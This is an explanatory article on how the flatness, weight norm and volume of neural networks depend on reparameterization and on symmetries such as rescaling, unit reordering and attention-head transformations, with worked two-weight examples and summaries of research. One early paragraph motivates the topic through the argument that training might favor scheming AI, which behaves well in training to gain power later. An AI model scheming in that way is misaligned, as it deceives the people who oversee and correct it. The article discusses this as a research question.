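# How Flatness, Norm and Volume Measures of Neural Networks Depend on Reparameterization and Symmetry

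## Flatness, norm and volume, and what it takes for them to be well defined

Researchers compute the flatness, weight norm and weight-space volume of trained neural networks, often hoping to measure how simple a network is. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for each input. Quite different weights can produce exactly the same outputs, and some of these three quantities then take different values even though the function is the same.

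Two weights are enough to see the problem. Take the network

f(x) = a · max(wx, 0).

The network f(x) = a·max(wx, 0) multiplies the input x by the weight w, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies what is left by the weight a. The function max(·, 0) is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. The value max(wx, 0) belongs to a hidden unit, so called because it is neither input nor output; large networks have many layers of such units. With a = 1 and w = 1, the network returns x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. It computes the same function with a = 2 and w = ½, because only the product aw matters when w is positive.

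Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number for how badly the network does on the training data. Suppose the data consist of one example, the input x = 1 with the correct output y = 1, and the loss is half the squared error. For positive w that gives

L(a, w) = ½(aw − 1)².

A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. Here every point (a, w) on the curve aw = 1 is a minimum, including (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1), and they all give the same function.

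### The three measures

Flatness is how little the loss rises when one moves the weights a short way from a minimum; sharpness is the opposite. The usual way to put a number on it goes through the Hessian, the table H of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … give the curvature in each of a set of perpendicular directions, and researchers boil them down to one number, either the largest eigenvalue or the sum of them all, the trace:

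tr H = λ₁ + λ₂ + …

At a minimum of the two-weight network, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 (along the curve aw = 1, where the loss does not change) and a² + w². Its trace and largest eigenvalue are therefore equal, and both are 2 at (1, 1). Curvature is only one way to measure flatness. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) describes flatness as "not well defined" across the literature and separates three versions: the size of the connected region where the loss stays low, the curvature, and the highest loss within a small ball around the minimum.

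The norm is simpler. One squares every weight and adds up the results,

‖θ‖² = θ₁² + θ₂² + …,

where θ stands for all the weights together. A common training method, weight decay, penalizes large values of this sum. For the two-weight network it is a² + w², which happens to coincide with the Hessian trace at a minimum. In larger networks the two generally differ.

Volume needs a prior, a probability distribution over weights that one fixes before training; often it is the distribution from which one draws the starting weights. The volume of a function f is then

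P( a network with weights drawn from the prior matches f to within ε ),

with ε a tolerance of one's choosing. There is also a local version, which counts only the region around one particular weight setting. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, take as that region all the points one can reach from the setting in a straight line without the behavior drifting further than the tolerance. They estimated it for Pythia 31M, a small language model, and got about one in 10 to the power 360 million. Numbers like that are normal here, and comparisons between networks have to work on the logarithm.

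These measures matter to people who worry about AI systems partly because of an argument about scheming, which is when a system behaves well in training only to gain power later. Some argue that training favors schemers because it favors simple goals, and so many goals would motivate scheming that some of them are very simple. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) finds discussions of this argument "problematically vague" about what simplicity is. It could be the length of the program needed to rewrite the network's algorithm, or the number of parameters the network uses for it. Carlsmith also warns that the claim that training favors simplicity becomes trivial if "simple" only means "probable beforehand". This warning applies with some force to volume, since volume is a prior probability. For the argument to apply to actual training, "simple" must refer to something measurable in a network,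 and flatness, norm and volume are the obvious candidates.

### Coordinates, symmetries and functions

A measure must meet three conditions to describe the network itself rather than how it is parameterized. Its value must stay the same under a change of coordinates, stay the same under a symmetry, and be equal for any two weight settings that compute the same function.

A change of coordinates, or reparameterization, describes the same weights with different numbers, just as a point can be given in polar instead of Cartesian coordinates. Engineers do this routinely. Weight normalization, for instance, stores a list of weights as a length and a direction. A simpler example is a change of units, such as A = 3a and W = 3w. The network with coordinates (1, 1) now has coordinates (3, 3), and the loss becomes ½(AW/9 − 1)². The network itself is unchanged, but its Hessian trace falls from 2 to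 2/9 and its squared norm rises from 2 to 18.

A symmetry leaves the coordinates alone and changes the weights themselves, in a way that keeps the function as it was. Doubling a and halving w is an example. It takes (1, 1) to (2, ½), and the trace and the squared norm both go from 2 to 4.25. (Dinh and colleagues pushed this rescaling to the extreme, and showed that a minimum with any curvature at all has an equivalent as sharp as one likes.)

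*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) opens with a figure comparing symmetry with reparameterization. The upper half shows a symmetry T, which maps a point θ in the weight space Θ to another point of Θ with the same loss, so L(θ) = L(T(θ)). The lower half shows a reparameterization, a smooth one-to-one map φ from Θ to a second space Ψ, which has its own loss function L̂(ψ) = L(φ⁻¹(ψ)). A symmetry therefore changes the weights but not the loss formula, whereas a reparameterization describes the same weights in new coordinates and changes the formula, as when ½(aw − 1)² became ½(AW/9 − 1)² above.

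A repair for reparameterization need not fix the problem with symmetry. Curvature depends on how fast the loss rises per unit of distance, so it requires a metric, a rule for measuring lengths in weight space. *Flatness After All?* (2025) notes that much of the literature on flatness assumes the ordinary metric without saying so. Kristiadi and colleagues write the metric as a matrix G, replace H with G⁻¹H, and convert G along with everything else when the coordinates change. In the tripled units, a step of 3 has to count as length 1, so G is 1/9 times the identity matrix, G⁻¹ is 9 times the identity, and the trace is 9 × 2/9 = 2 again. The invariance holds for any metric, including the ordinary one, as long as G is converted with the coordinates. But with the ordinary metric the trace at (2, ½) is still 4.25, so the repair does not address symmetry, which Kristiadi and colleagues expressly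 leave to future work.

Volume passes the coordinate test if the prior is converted too. If a and w each have a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, then A and W have Gaussian priors with standard deviation 3, and every region of weight space keeps its probability. It is an easy mistake to use standard deviation 1 again for A and W, which changes the prior along with the units. Kristiadi and colleagues discuss two common ways of writing very wide networks that look like reparameterizations of each other. They argue that these are two different models with different priors, although the same Gaussian formula appears in both.

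Papers do not use "reparameterization" and "symmetry" consistently. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) calls measures "reparametrisation invariant" if they do not change when layers are rescaled, which is a symmetry. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses "reparametrization" for a map of the weights that preserves the network function, and claims that such a map can make the Hessian trace arbitrarily large or small. Rescaling can make the trace arbitrarily large, but it cannot make it arbitrarily small even in the two-weight network, because a² + w² cannot drop below 2 while aw = 1. To know what "reparameterization-invariant" means in a given paper, a reader therefore needs to check which transformations the proof covers.

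The remaining requirement is that any two weight settings with the same function get the same value. This is stricter than invariance under a chosen symmetry, because the symmetry may connect only some of the settings that have the same function. For example, (0, 1) and (5, 0) both give the output 0 for every input, but no rescaling turns one into the other, since a zero weight multiplied by a positive number stays zero. A measure could therefore be invariant under every rescaling and still give these two settings different values.

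The volume of a function is defined from the function itself, so it is the same for all parameters that compute that function. Local volume can differ between such parameters. Under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 and a small tolerance, the local volume around (2, ½) is about a third of that around (1, 1), because the two regions have the same area but the prior density is lower further from the origin.

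This problem also affects measures used in practice. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines a proxy for flatness that other researchers have used both to certify that a classifier resists small disturbances and as a training penalty. The classifier's last layer has one row of weights per class, and the predicted probabilities depend only on differences between the class scores, so adding the same vector to every row leaves all predictions unchanged. The proxy, however, contains the squared norm of that layer, so it grows without limit as the added vector grows. Even a textbook convention, setting the row of one reference class to zero, doubles the proxy on average over the choice of class, compared with rows that average to zero. Opazo therefore concludes that the proxy "is not a function of the predictor".

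Opazo separates this from the question of whether the proxy is a valid upper bound on the flatness quantity it replaces. The proxy is a valid bound in all of the equivalent forms, but a valid bound need not be a property of the network's behavior. Subtracting the average row first makes the proxy invariant to the shift. Opazo claims invariance only to this symmetry, so the repaired proxy has not yet passed the stricter test of depending only on the network's behavior.

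### Choices that remain

A measure can pass all three tests and still depend on a choice of prior, metric, tolerance, or set of inputs on which to compare behavior. The Pythia figure above holds for the model's own initialization distribution and a tolerance of 0.01 nats of KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), averaged over a particular collection of text. Other choices would give a different figure. Once these choices are fixed, volume assigns one number to each function. The Hessian trace has a different defect, since it assigns both 2 and 4.25 to one function even after the metric and data are fixed.

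These choices can still decide which function has more volume. The two-weight network returns kx for positive x, where k = aw. Suppose each weight has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1. If matching a function means getting k right to within 0.01, the function with k = 0.1 has nearly six times the volume of the one with k = 1. If it means getting k right to within one percent, the function with k = 1 has about 1.7 times the volume of the other. Both tolerances sound reasonable, but they rank the functions in opposite orders. The choice of inputs matters too. If networks are compared only on negative values of x, all settings with positive w behave identically, since they all return 0 there.

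Some choices make the measure useless. Scherlis and Belrose found that real regions of near-constant behavior can have infinite ordinary volume, measured without a prior. For example, some pixels in a set of digit images are never used, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without effect. Under a Gaussian prior, the same region has a finite probability. Program length, Carlsmith's other notion of simplicity, also depends on a choice, that of the programming language or, in theory, the universal Turing machine. The usual reply is that this adds only a constant, but Carlsmith is unsure when such constants matter.

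A choice of this kind was already part of the argument that first tied flatness to simplicity. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, building on their conference paper *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, asked how many bits it takes to write a network's weights down. At a sharp minimum one must give the weights precisely; at a flat one, rough values will do. Their coding scheme starts from the interval of values that a weight may take, cuts it in half, records with a 1 or a 0 which half contains the weight, and repeats this until the remaining interval lies within the range that leaves the outputs nearly unchanged. If weight i can vary by Δᵢ in either direction, the bill for all the weights is

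−(log₂ Δ₁ + log₂ Δ₂ + …) + constant,

so each doubling of a weight's range saves a bit. The principle of minimum description length, which prefers the model that allows the shortest description of itself and the data together, then suggests that flat minima overfit less.

The constant contains the starting interval, which acts as a prior. Changing the units rescales both the tolerated range Δᵢ and the starting interval, so the number of halvings stays the same even though Δᵢ changes. Dinh and colleagues identify a similar problem, noting that a change of parameters affects flatness but not the KL divergence in the underlying Bayesian argument. Scherlis and Belrose include the prior explicitly. With a Gaussian prior, their description length for a region gets shorter as the region gets larger and as the weights inside it get closer to zero. Flatness is roughly meant to capture the size of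 the region, and the norm is the distance from zero.

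## Weight changes that leave a network's function unchanged

Doubling a and halving w in the two-weight network is one of many weight changes that affect no output. The orbit of θ is the set of all weight settings that the network's symmetries turn θ into. In the two-weight network, the orbit of (1, 1) under rescaling is the part of the curve aw = 1 where both weights are positive. Larger networks have several kinds of symmetry, depending on their architecture, and a measure that doesn't change under one kind can change under another.

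### Rescaling and reordering hidden units

In a larger network a hidden unit has a list of incoming weights w, a constant b (the bias) that it adds to its weighted input, and a list of outgoing weights a, one for each unit it feeds. If the activation function is ReLU, one can multiply everything that comes in by a positive number α and divide everything that goes out by it:

(w, b, a) → (αw, αb, a/α).

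The output stays the same because max(αz, 0) = α · max(z, 0) for positive α, so that

(a/α) · max(αw·x + αb, 0) = (a/α) · α · max(w·x + b, 0) = a · max(w·x + b, 0).

Every unit has its own α, so a network with 1,000 hidden ReLU units generally has 1,000 independent directions in which its weights can move without changing the function. Dinh and colleagues use the special case in which a whole layer shares one α, and note that networks with leaky ReLU or maxout units, and purely linear networks, can be rescaled in the same way. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) extends the rescaling to any activation function σ with σ(αz) = α^p σ(z) by dividing the outgoing weights by α^p. For a unit that squares its input, p is 2.

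Reordering the units of a layer works with any activation function that treats each unit separately. Write W₁ for the matrix of weights into the hidden layer, W₂ for the matrix of weights out of it, and P for a permutation matrix, which does nothing but reorder the entries of a list. The change is

(W₂, W₁) → (W₂Pᵀ, PW₁),

and the check is

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

The first step holds because σ acts on every entry in the same way, so the entries can be reordered before or after applying it. The second holds because Pᵀ undoes P. A layer of n distinct units therefore has n! copies in weight space, or 3,628,800 for ten units, and the counts for separate layers multiply. These copies are isolated points, whereas rescaling moves the weights along a continuous curve.

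### The symmetries of current language models

Language models are mostly transformers, and few current ones use plain ReLU. Their characteristic component is the attention head. For each position in the text the head computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the model's representation of that position by matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. The products of queries with keys determine how much of each position's value flows into the result, and a fourth matrix W_O maps the result back. Up to a constant factor, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V,

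output = softmax(QKᵀ) V W_O,

where softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. One can now insert any invertible matrix A between queries and keys, replacing Q by QA and K by K(A⁻¹)ᵀ, since

QA · (K(A⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = QAA⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ.

We can also insert an invertible matrix B between values and output without changing the function, because (VB)(B⁻¹W_O) = VW_O. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) states that an attention head depends on its four matrices only through two products.

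Two common design choices shrink the symmetry between queries and keys. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) mark a token's position by rotating each pair of coordinates in its query and key through an angle that depends on the position. The inserted matrix must then commute with these rotations. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) derives that only a rotation combined with a scaling, chosen separately for each pair of coordinates, meets this condition. This leaves D free numbers instead of D² for a head of width D. Grouped-query attention makes several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, so the whole group must also share the inserted matrix. In a layer with 32 heads of width 128 in 8 groups, the two choices together reduce the free numbers between queries and keys from 524,288 to 1,024. RoPE does not affect the values, so *GaugeQuant*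 (2026) can rotate each group's values freely to help store weights at low precision. It does not use the query–key symmetry, which it treats as too small to be useful for this purpose.

The hidden units between attention layers are now often gated. In the common version, SwiGLU, each unit multiplies two numbers together, and the layer computes the sum over units of

a · s(g·x) · (v·x), with s(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

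The factor v·x is linear, so multiplying v by any nonzero c and dividing a by c leaves the function unchanged. The gate weights g cannot be rescaled this way, because multiplying the input of s by a constant does not generally multiply its output by the same constant. For example, s(2) is about 1.76, while 2 · s(1) is about 1.46. In these models, the ReLU rescaling therefore applies only to the linear branch. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) checks a block in the style of Meta's LLaMA models, which combines SwiGLU, RoPE and grouped queries, and finds that rescalings between query and key, value and output, and the linear branch and its output all leave the function exactly unchanged.

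Normalization layers allow some weights to be rescaled without a compensating change elsewhere. Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides the result by the list's standard deviation. If the list is Wx, replacing W with cW for a positive c multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation by c, so c cancels. A weight matrix that feeds directly into such a layer can therefore be rescaled to any positive norm without changing the network's function. In practice the invariance is very slightly inexact, because implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.

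Scaling a single weight matrix in a LLaMA-style model generally changes the network's function. Each layer reads from and adds to a running sum called the residual stream, which RMSNorm divides by its root mean square before the layer uses it. Enlarging one matrix that writes into the stream changes that matrix's share of the sum. To keep each layer's normalized input the same, one has to scale everything that writes into the stream, including the token embeddings, by the same positive factor c.

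Rotating the residual stream can also leave a network's function unchanged. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, points out that in RMSNorm models one can fold the normalization layer's weights into the matrices that read from the stream, then apply any rotation to the stream and undo it in those matrices. With layer normalization, this works only for rotations that preserve the direction of the mean.

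At the output end there is the shift from the last section. If h is the final representation and W has one row per token, adding the same vector v to every row raises every score by the same amount v·h, and

e^(zᵢ + v·h) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ + v·h) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

Some models use one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them at the end. In these models, this shift and the common scaling of the residual stream no longer leave the function unchanged, because changing the matrix at one end of the network also changes it at the other.

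### Which of them change norms and curvature

A reordering of units is a reordering of the coordinates of θ. It turns θ into Πθ, where Π is a large permutation matrix. The sum of squared weights has the same terms in a different order, so the norm stays the same. For the Hessian, one differentiates L(Πθ) = L(θ) twice and gets

Πᵀ H(Πθ) Π = H(θ).

Since Πᵀ is the inverse of Π, the two Hessians are the same matrix in differently ordered coordinates, so they have the same eigenvalues. The argument also holds for every rotation. It fails for rescalings because a rescaling matrix, with entries like α and 1/α, is not the inverse of its transpose. This is why the trace at (2, ½) could differ from the trace at (1, 1).

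The output shift adds a fixed amount to the weights. This translation does not change the curvature of the loss surface, so the Hessian is the same before and after, and only the norm changes.

| Weight change | In a LLaMA-style model | Norm | Hessian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling a ReLU unit | absent | can change | can change |
| Reordering hidden units | present | same | same |
| Matrix between query and key | present, but restricted | same only for rotations | same only for rotations |
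| Matrix between value and output | present, one per group | same only for rotations | same only for rotations |
| Rescaling the linear branch of a gated unit | present | can change | can change |
| Rotating the residual stream | present | same | same |
| Scaling all that writes into the stream | present if embedding and output are separate | can change | can change |
| Common vector on output rows | present if embedding and output are separate | can change | same |

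Even a rotation can change a quantity that depends on the choice of coordinates. Karasan tested a procedure for choosing how many components to use to summarize a model's internal representations. In a control that isolated the effect of rotation, rotating the coordinates changed the number chosen in 1,141 of 1,200 cases, although the model's function stayed the same.

### Distances and straight paths between networks

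Permutations cause problems when one compares two networks. For example, a network with two hidden ReLU units that have incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1 computes max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), which is |x|. Swapping the units changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1 and leaves the function unchanged, but the two weight settings are 2√2 apart. At the midpoint between them, both incoming weights are 0, and the network returns 0 for every input.

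Researchers measure this effect with the loss barrier, the largest amount by which the loss on the line between two trained networks exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the two networks' losses. When the barrier is close to zero, they call the networks linearly mode connected. Two networks trained from different random starting weights usually have a high barrier between them.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, proposed three algorithms that reorder one network's units to match another's before comparing them. One criterion is to choose the permutation that minimizes the Euclidean distance between the two sets of weights. In the |x| example, this would swap the units back and give a distance of zero. After alignment, they found a loss barrier of zero between ResNet image classifiers trained separately on CIFAR-10. They argue that, up to permutation, the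 loss landscape often has nearly a single basin, though they also construct a counterexample.

Aligning transformers takes more than permutations. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, 2025) also uses rotations and general invertible maps, and reports low or zero barriers between separately trained GPT-2 models. At larger scale, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) finds low barriers for the Pythia models up to 6.9 billion weights but a significantly higher one for OLMo-7B. Some of the improvement attributed to alignment may also come from model size, since in the experiments of *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) widening the models made the merged network as good as the originals without any permutation. Symmetries therefore explain a good part of the apparent distance between trained networks,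 but the evidence doesn't show that they explain all of it.

Counting volume is the other place where permutations matter, because each of the n! copies adds to the weight space that a function occupies.

### Networks built with fewer symmetries

In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) built networks that lack these symmetries. In their W-asymmetric networks, randomly chosen entries in each row of a weight matrix stay fixed at random values throughout training. Because each row has a different pattern of fixed entries, the units are no longer interchangeable. Their σ-asymmetric networks replace the activation function with one that mixes the units through a fixed random matrix F, σ(x) = η(Fx) ⊙ x, where η squashes each entry to between 0 and 1 and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. They prove that this function has neither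 the permutation nor the rescaling symmetry. For W-asymmetric networks, they prove only that the permutation symmetry is absent.

They then trained pairs of networks and measured how much the test loss at the midpoint between the two sets of weights exceeded the average of the two networks' test losses. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, the excess was 3.29 for standard networks, 2.04 after Git Re-Basin, 2.52 for σ-asymmetric networks and 0.93 for W-asymmetric ones. For ResNets eight times as wide, it was 2.64, 0.51, 1.49 and 0.03. The loss fell steadily along the straight line from the starting weights to the trained weights for all 300 W-asymmetric ResNets they tested, compared with 26.3% of the standard ones. Networks with fewer symmetries also did better in Bayesian training, which here approximates a probability distribution over weights with a single-peaked Gaussian, although the true distribution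 has at least one peak per symmetric copy. In this setting, a 16-layer network's accuracy was 13.5% in its standard form and 55.2% in its W-asymmetric form.

These results may not be due only to removing symmetries, because the construction also changes other things. The fixed entries worked well only when they were much larger than the trained ones, with a standard deviation of 1 against roughly 0.03 in one example. Both networks in a pair also had the same fixed entries. The trained W-asymmetric networks were often about as far apart as standard ones, so the better paths did not come from the networks lying closer together.

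*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) analyzes how large a unit's trainable weights must be for it to compute a given function on the inputs it actually receives. Fixing some weights at zero often does little to stop units from swapping functions. A unit with no connection to one pixel, for example, can usually recover the information from neighboring pixels without needing large trainable weights. When the fixed weights are large and random, units need large trainable weights to swap functions. Such fixed weights also make a layer's output change almost linearly along the path between two networks, which directly lowers the loss barrier. But Bürgin and colleagues argue that a network dominated by fixed weights learns fewer features of its own. Their analysis also implies that a symmetry can be absent for inputs in general and still hold approximately for the data,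 so two networks may behave alike on the data even if they differ on other inputs.

### Symmetries that exist only at some weights

All the changes so far work from any starting point. Others leave the function alone only if the weights already have a special form. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, study networks of the form f(x) = Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x). If two units have the same incoming weights w, then

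a₁σ(w·x) + a₂σ(w·x) = (a₁ + a₂)σ(w·x),

and only the sum of the outgoing weights matters. One can add any t to a₁ and subtract it from a₂, which amounts to splitting one unit into two in a different proportion. If a unit has outgoing weight zero, it is dead, and its incoming weights can take any value. The same freedom belongs to a group of units with equal incoming weights whose outgoing weights add up to zero.

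These moves can connect the separate copies that permutations produce. Suppose a network needs r hidden units to reach zero loss, and its solution is unique apart from reordering. It then has r! isolated solutions. If we add a dead unit, we can set its incoming weights equal to those of unit 1 without changing the function. We can then shift unit 1's outgoing weight to the added unit, keeping the sum fixed. Unit 1 is now dead and can be made a copy of another unit in the same way. Repeating these steps can swap any two units while the loss stays at zero. Şimşek and colleagues prove that one extra unit in each hidden layer is enough to join all the solutions into one connected set. For three needed units and one spare, this set consists of 60 flat pieces, 24 with a dead unit and 36 with a duplicate.

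Training does reach weights with redundant hidden units, at least in small cases. Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 networks of width 10 on data generated by a network of width 4, and every one reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. All 500 hidden units were either copies of the original four or members of groups that cancel out, including 34 dead units. The researchers chose an activation function that fits their theorem, which does not cover ReLU because ReLU units can also be rescaled without changing the network's function.

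Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use "hidden" for any symmetry of a ReLU network beyond permutation and rescaling, and describe four ways one can arise. A unit may be inactive for every input, so small changes to its weights have no effect. A later layer may erase distinctions that earlier layers made. A layer's activations may all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, so a unit in the next layer can tilt its dividing boundary around that subspace without effect. Or two units in consecutive layers may never be active together, so the weight between them doesn't matter.

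A small example of the last case has two units in the first hidden layer, max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), and one unit in the next:

max( c · max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), 0 ).

For any c that is zero or negative, the network returns 0 when x is positive and −x when x is negative. Networks with c = −1 and c = −100 therefore compute the same function, but no rescaling or reordering turns one into the other.

Grigsby and colleagues prove that if no layer is narrower than the input, a region of weight space with positive volume has no hidden symmetries. To see how common hidden symmetries are, they drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several architectures and estimated how many independent ways small weight changes can alter the function. A network that attains the maximum for its architecture probably has no hidden symmetries. At depth 4, 25%, 48% and 66% of the networks attained it for widths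 5, 10 and 15. At depth 6, only 1%, 3% and 5% did. The experiments show that hidden symmetries need not be rare, but they are weak evidence about large trained models because the networks were tiny and untrained, and the share rose with width only when the input grew along with the layers.

The set of weights that compute one function can be larger than any orbit under the network's symmetries. In *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) give examples where this set is disconnected, and others where the symmetries cannot map every member to every other. Some symmetries were also unknown until recently. In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) built an automated search that found new ones and also works on pretrained transformers.

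A measure that is unchanged by rescaling and reordering can therefore still differ between networks that compute the same function. In the example with c, one such measure is the sum, over all routes from input to output, of the squared product of the weights along each route. Rescaling a unit multiplies one weight on each route through it by α and divides another by α, and reordering only rearranges the terms, so neither changes the sum. Yet the sum equals c² + 1, which is 2 for c = −1 and 10,001 for c = −100, while both networks compute max(−x, 0).

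## How rescaling weights makes a flat minimum sharp

Rescaling a ReLU unit can change the curvature of the loss without changing the network's function. Dinh and colleagues used this fact to challenge a popular explanation of why neural networks generalize, meaning that they do well on examples they never saw in training. Generalization needs explaining because many networks have enough weights to memorize their training data. The popular explanation was that training tends to end at flat minima and that flat minima generalize.

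Some of the evidence that flat minima generalize better came from experiments on batch size, the number of examples used for each weight update. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) found that large batches led to minima where the loss was more sensitive to small weight changes, and that the resulting networks generalized worse.

### Three definitions of flatness

Dinh and colleagues define three versions of flatness. One is the volume of the largest connected region around a minimum θ in which the loss stays below L(θ) + ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance. In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer of weights is zero, so it cannot distinguish between these minima.

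The curvature version uses the Hessian's trace or its spectral norm, which at a minimum is just the largest eigenvalue.

In the last version, called ε-sharpness, ε is a distance in weight space. One finds the highest loss L_max among all weight settings within distance ε of θ and computes

ε-sharpness = (L_max − L(θ)) / (1 + L(θ)).

The ε-sharpness is a slightly modified form of the measure in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, which used that measure in place of Hessian eigenvalues because it takes less computation. Near a minimum, the loss rises fastest along the Hessian eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue λ, by about ½λε² over a distance ε, so the ε-sharpness is roughly λε² / (2(1 + L(θ))).

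### What rescaling does to the Hessian

Write θ₁ for all the weights into the hidden layer and θ₂ for all the weights out of it. For any positive α,

L(αθ₁, θ₂/α) = L(θ₁, θ₂).

Now differentiate both sides twice with respect to θ₁. The chain rule produces a factor α each time on the left, so α² times the new curvature equals the old curvature. Differentiating twice with respect to θ₂ produces 1/α² instead, and differentiating once with respect to each produces α · 1/α = 1. If H₁₁, H₁₂ and H₂₂ are the matching blocks of the old Hessian, the blocks of the new one are

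H₁₁/α², H₁₂ and α²H₂₂.

The two-weight network has θ₁ = w and θ₂ = a. Differentiating ½(aw − 1)² twice gives a curvature of a² in the direction of w, a curvature of w² in the direction of a, and a mixed derivative of 2aw − 1. At every minimum aw = 1, so the mixed derivative is 1 and the determinant of the Hessian, a²w² − 1, is 0. One eigenvalue is therefore 0, and the other equals the trace, a² + w².

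At a = w = 1, both curvatures are 1 and the eigenvalues are 0 and 2. Rescaling with α = 10 gives w = 10 and a = 0.1. The curvature in the direction of w drops to 0.01, the curvature in the direction of a rises to 100, and the eigenvalues become 0 and 100.01. The network still returns x for every positive x, but adding 0.1 to a now raises the output at x = 1 from 1 to 2 and the loss from 0 to 0.5. At a = w = 1, the same step raises the output only to 1.1 and the loss to 0.005.

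### What the theorems cover

One diagonal entry of the Hessian is enough to prove in general that rescaling can make the spectral norm arbitrarily large. If the Hessian at a minimum is not zero, its trace is positive, so at least one diagonal entry γ is positive. Suppose γ belongs to a weight in θ₁. Rescaling turns it into γ/α², which exceeds any number M once α is smaller than √(γ/M). The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as every diagonal entry, so it exceeds M too. If γ belongs to θ₂, rescaling turns it into γα², so a large α has the same effect. The trace is at least as large as the top eigenvalue, so it also grows without limit.

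So if any minimum generalizes better than a given one, there is also a minimum that is both sharper and better at generalizing than the given one. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* takes its title from this result.

This theorem guarantees only one large eigenvalue, and under some definitions a minimum with a few sharp directions still counts as flat if most directions are flat. Dinh and colleagues therefore also show how to raise more eigenvalues in a deeper network with K weight matrices. They divide every matrix except the one with the fewest weights by a factor β and multiply that one by β^(K−1), which leaves the function unchanged. The rescaling multiplies the curvature with respect to each of the other matrices by β². If the Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest matrix has n weights, at least r − n eigenvalues can be made larger than any chosen number.

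Suppose three matrices have 500, 500 and 50 weights and 200 eigenvalues are nonzero. Rescaling can then make at least 200 − 50 = 150 of them as large as one likes. In the two-weight network, r − n is 1 − 1 = 0, so this bound doesn't guarantee any large eigenvalues and only the theorem about the top eigenvalue applies. Biases can also reduce how many eigenvalues rescaling can raise. Dinh and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that this number is high in thin, deep networks, so that most eigenvalues could be made large there.

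Shrinking the first layer until its norm equals ε, and scaling up the next layer to compensate, can make a flat minimum sharp as measured by ε-sharpness. The ball of radius ε around the new weights contains a point where the first layer is zero and the network gives the same output for every input. The highest loss in the ball is therefore at least as high as the loss of the best constant function. In the two-weight network, shrinking either weight works. With ε = 0.1, the ball around a = 0.1, w = 10 includes a point with a = 0, where the network always returns 0, and the ε-sharpness is about 0.5. At a = w = 1 it is about 0.011.

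*Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* could not find a similar trick for a variant that searches for the highest loss only within a random subspace. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* also used this variant, with a 100-dimensional subspace.

Rescaling is much less effective at flattening a minimum than at sharpening one. In the two-weight network, for example, the trace could not fall below 2. More generally, if A is the trace of H₁₁ and B is the trace of H₂₂, the trace after rescaling the layer is A/α² + Bα², which is never less than 2√(AB) when A and B are positive. The theorems thus show that a good minimum can be sharp, but not that every bad minimum can be as flat as the good ones.

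### The argument from changes of coordinates

Dinh and colleagues make a separate argument from reparameterization. Suppose a network has a single weight θ, and we describe it by a new number η, with θ = g(η). The second derivative of the loss in the new coordinate is

L″(θ) · g′(η)² + L′(θ) · g″(η).

At a minimum L′ is zero, so only the first term remains. If two minima both have curvature 1, we can choose a g that turns one unit of η into ten units of θ near one minimum and into one unit near the other. Their curvatures in η are then 100 and 1. Dinh and colleagues construct similar changes of coordinates that act only inside a small ball around one minimum, so we can use them to change the relative flatness of any finite number of minima.

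The problem arises in practice with weight normalization, which writes a list of weights of length s as s · v/‖v‖. Multiplying v by a positive α leaves the weights unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to v by α². No other weight has to shrink in return, so one can make the minimum as flat or as sharp in v as one likes. Dinh and colleagues conclude that a correlation between flatness and the behavior of a function has no meaning until one specifies the parameterization.

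Pouplin, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *On the Curvature of the Loss Landscape*, argue that this comparison is flawed because Dinh and colleagues measured the flatness of both versions of the network in one shared space, when each version should be measured in its own. This is a fair reply to the argument from coordinates, as the example of the tripled units showed. But it does not answer the rescaling argument, because (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) are two points in the same space with the same rule for lengths.

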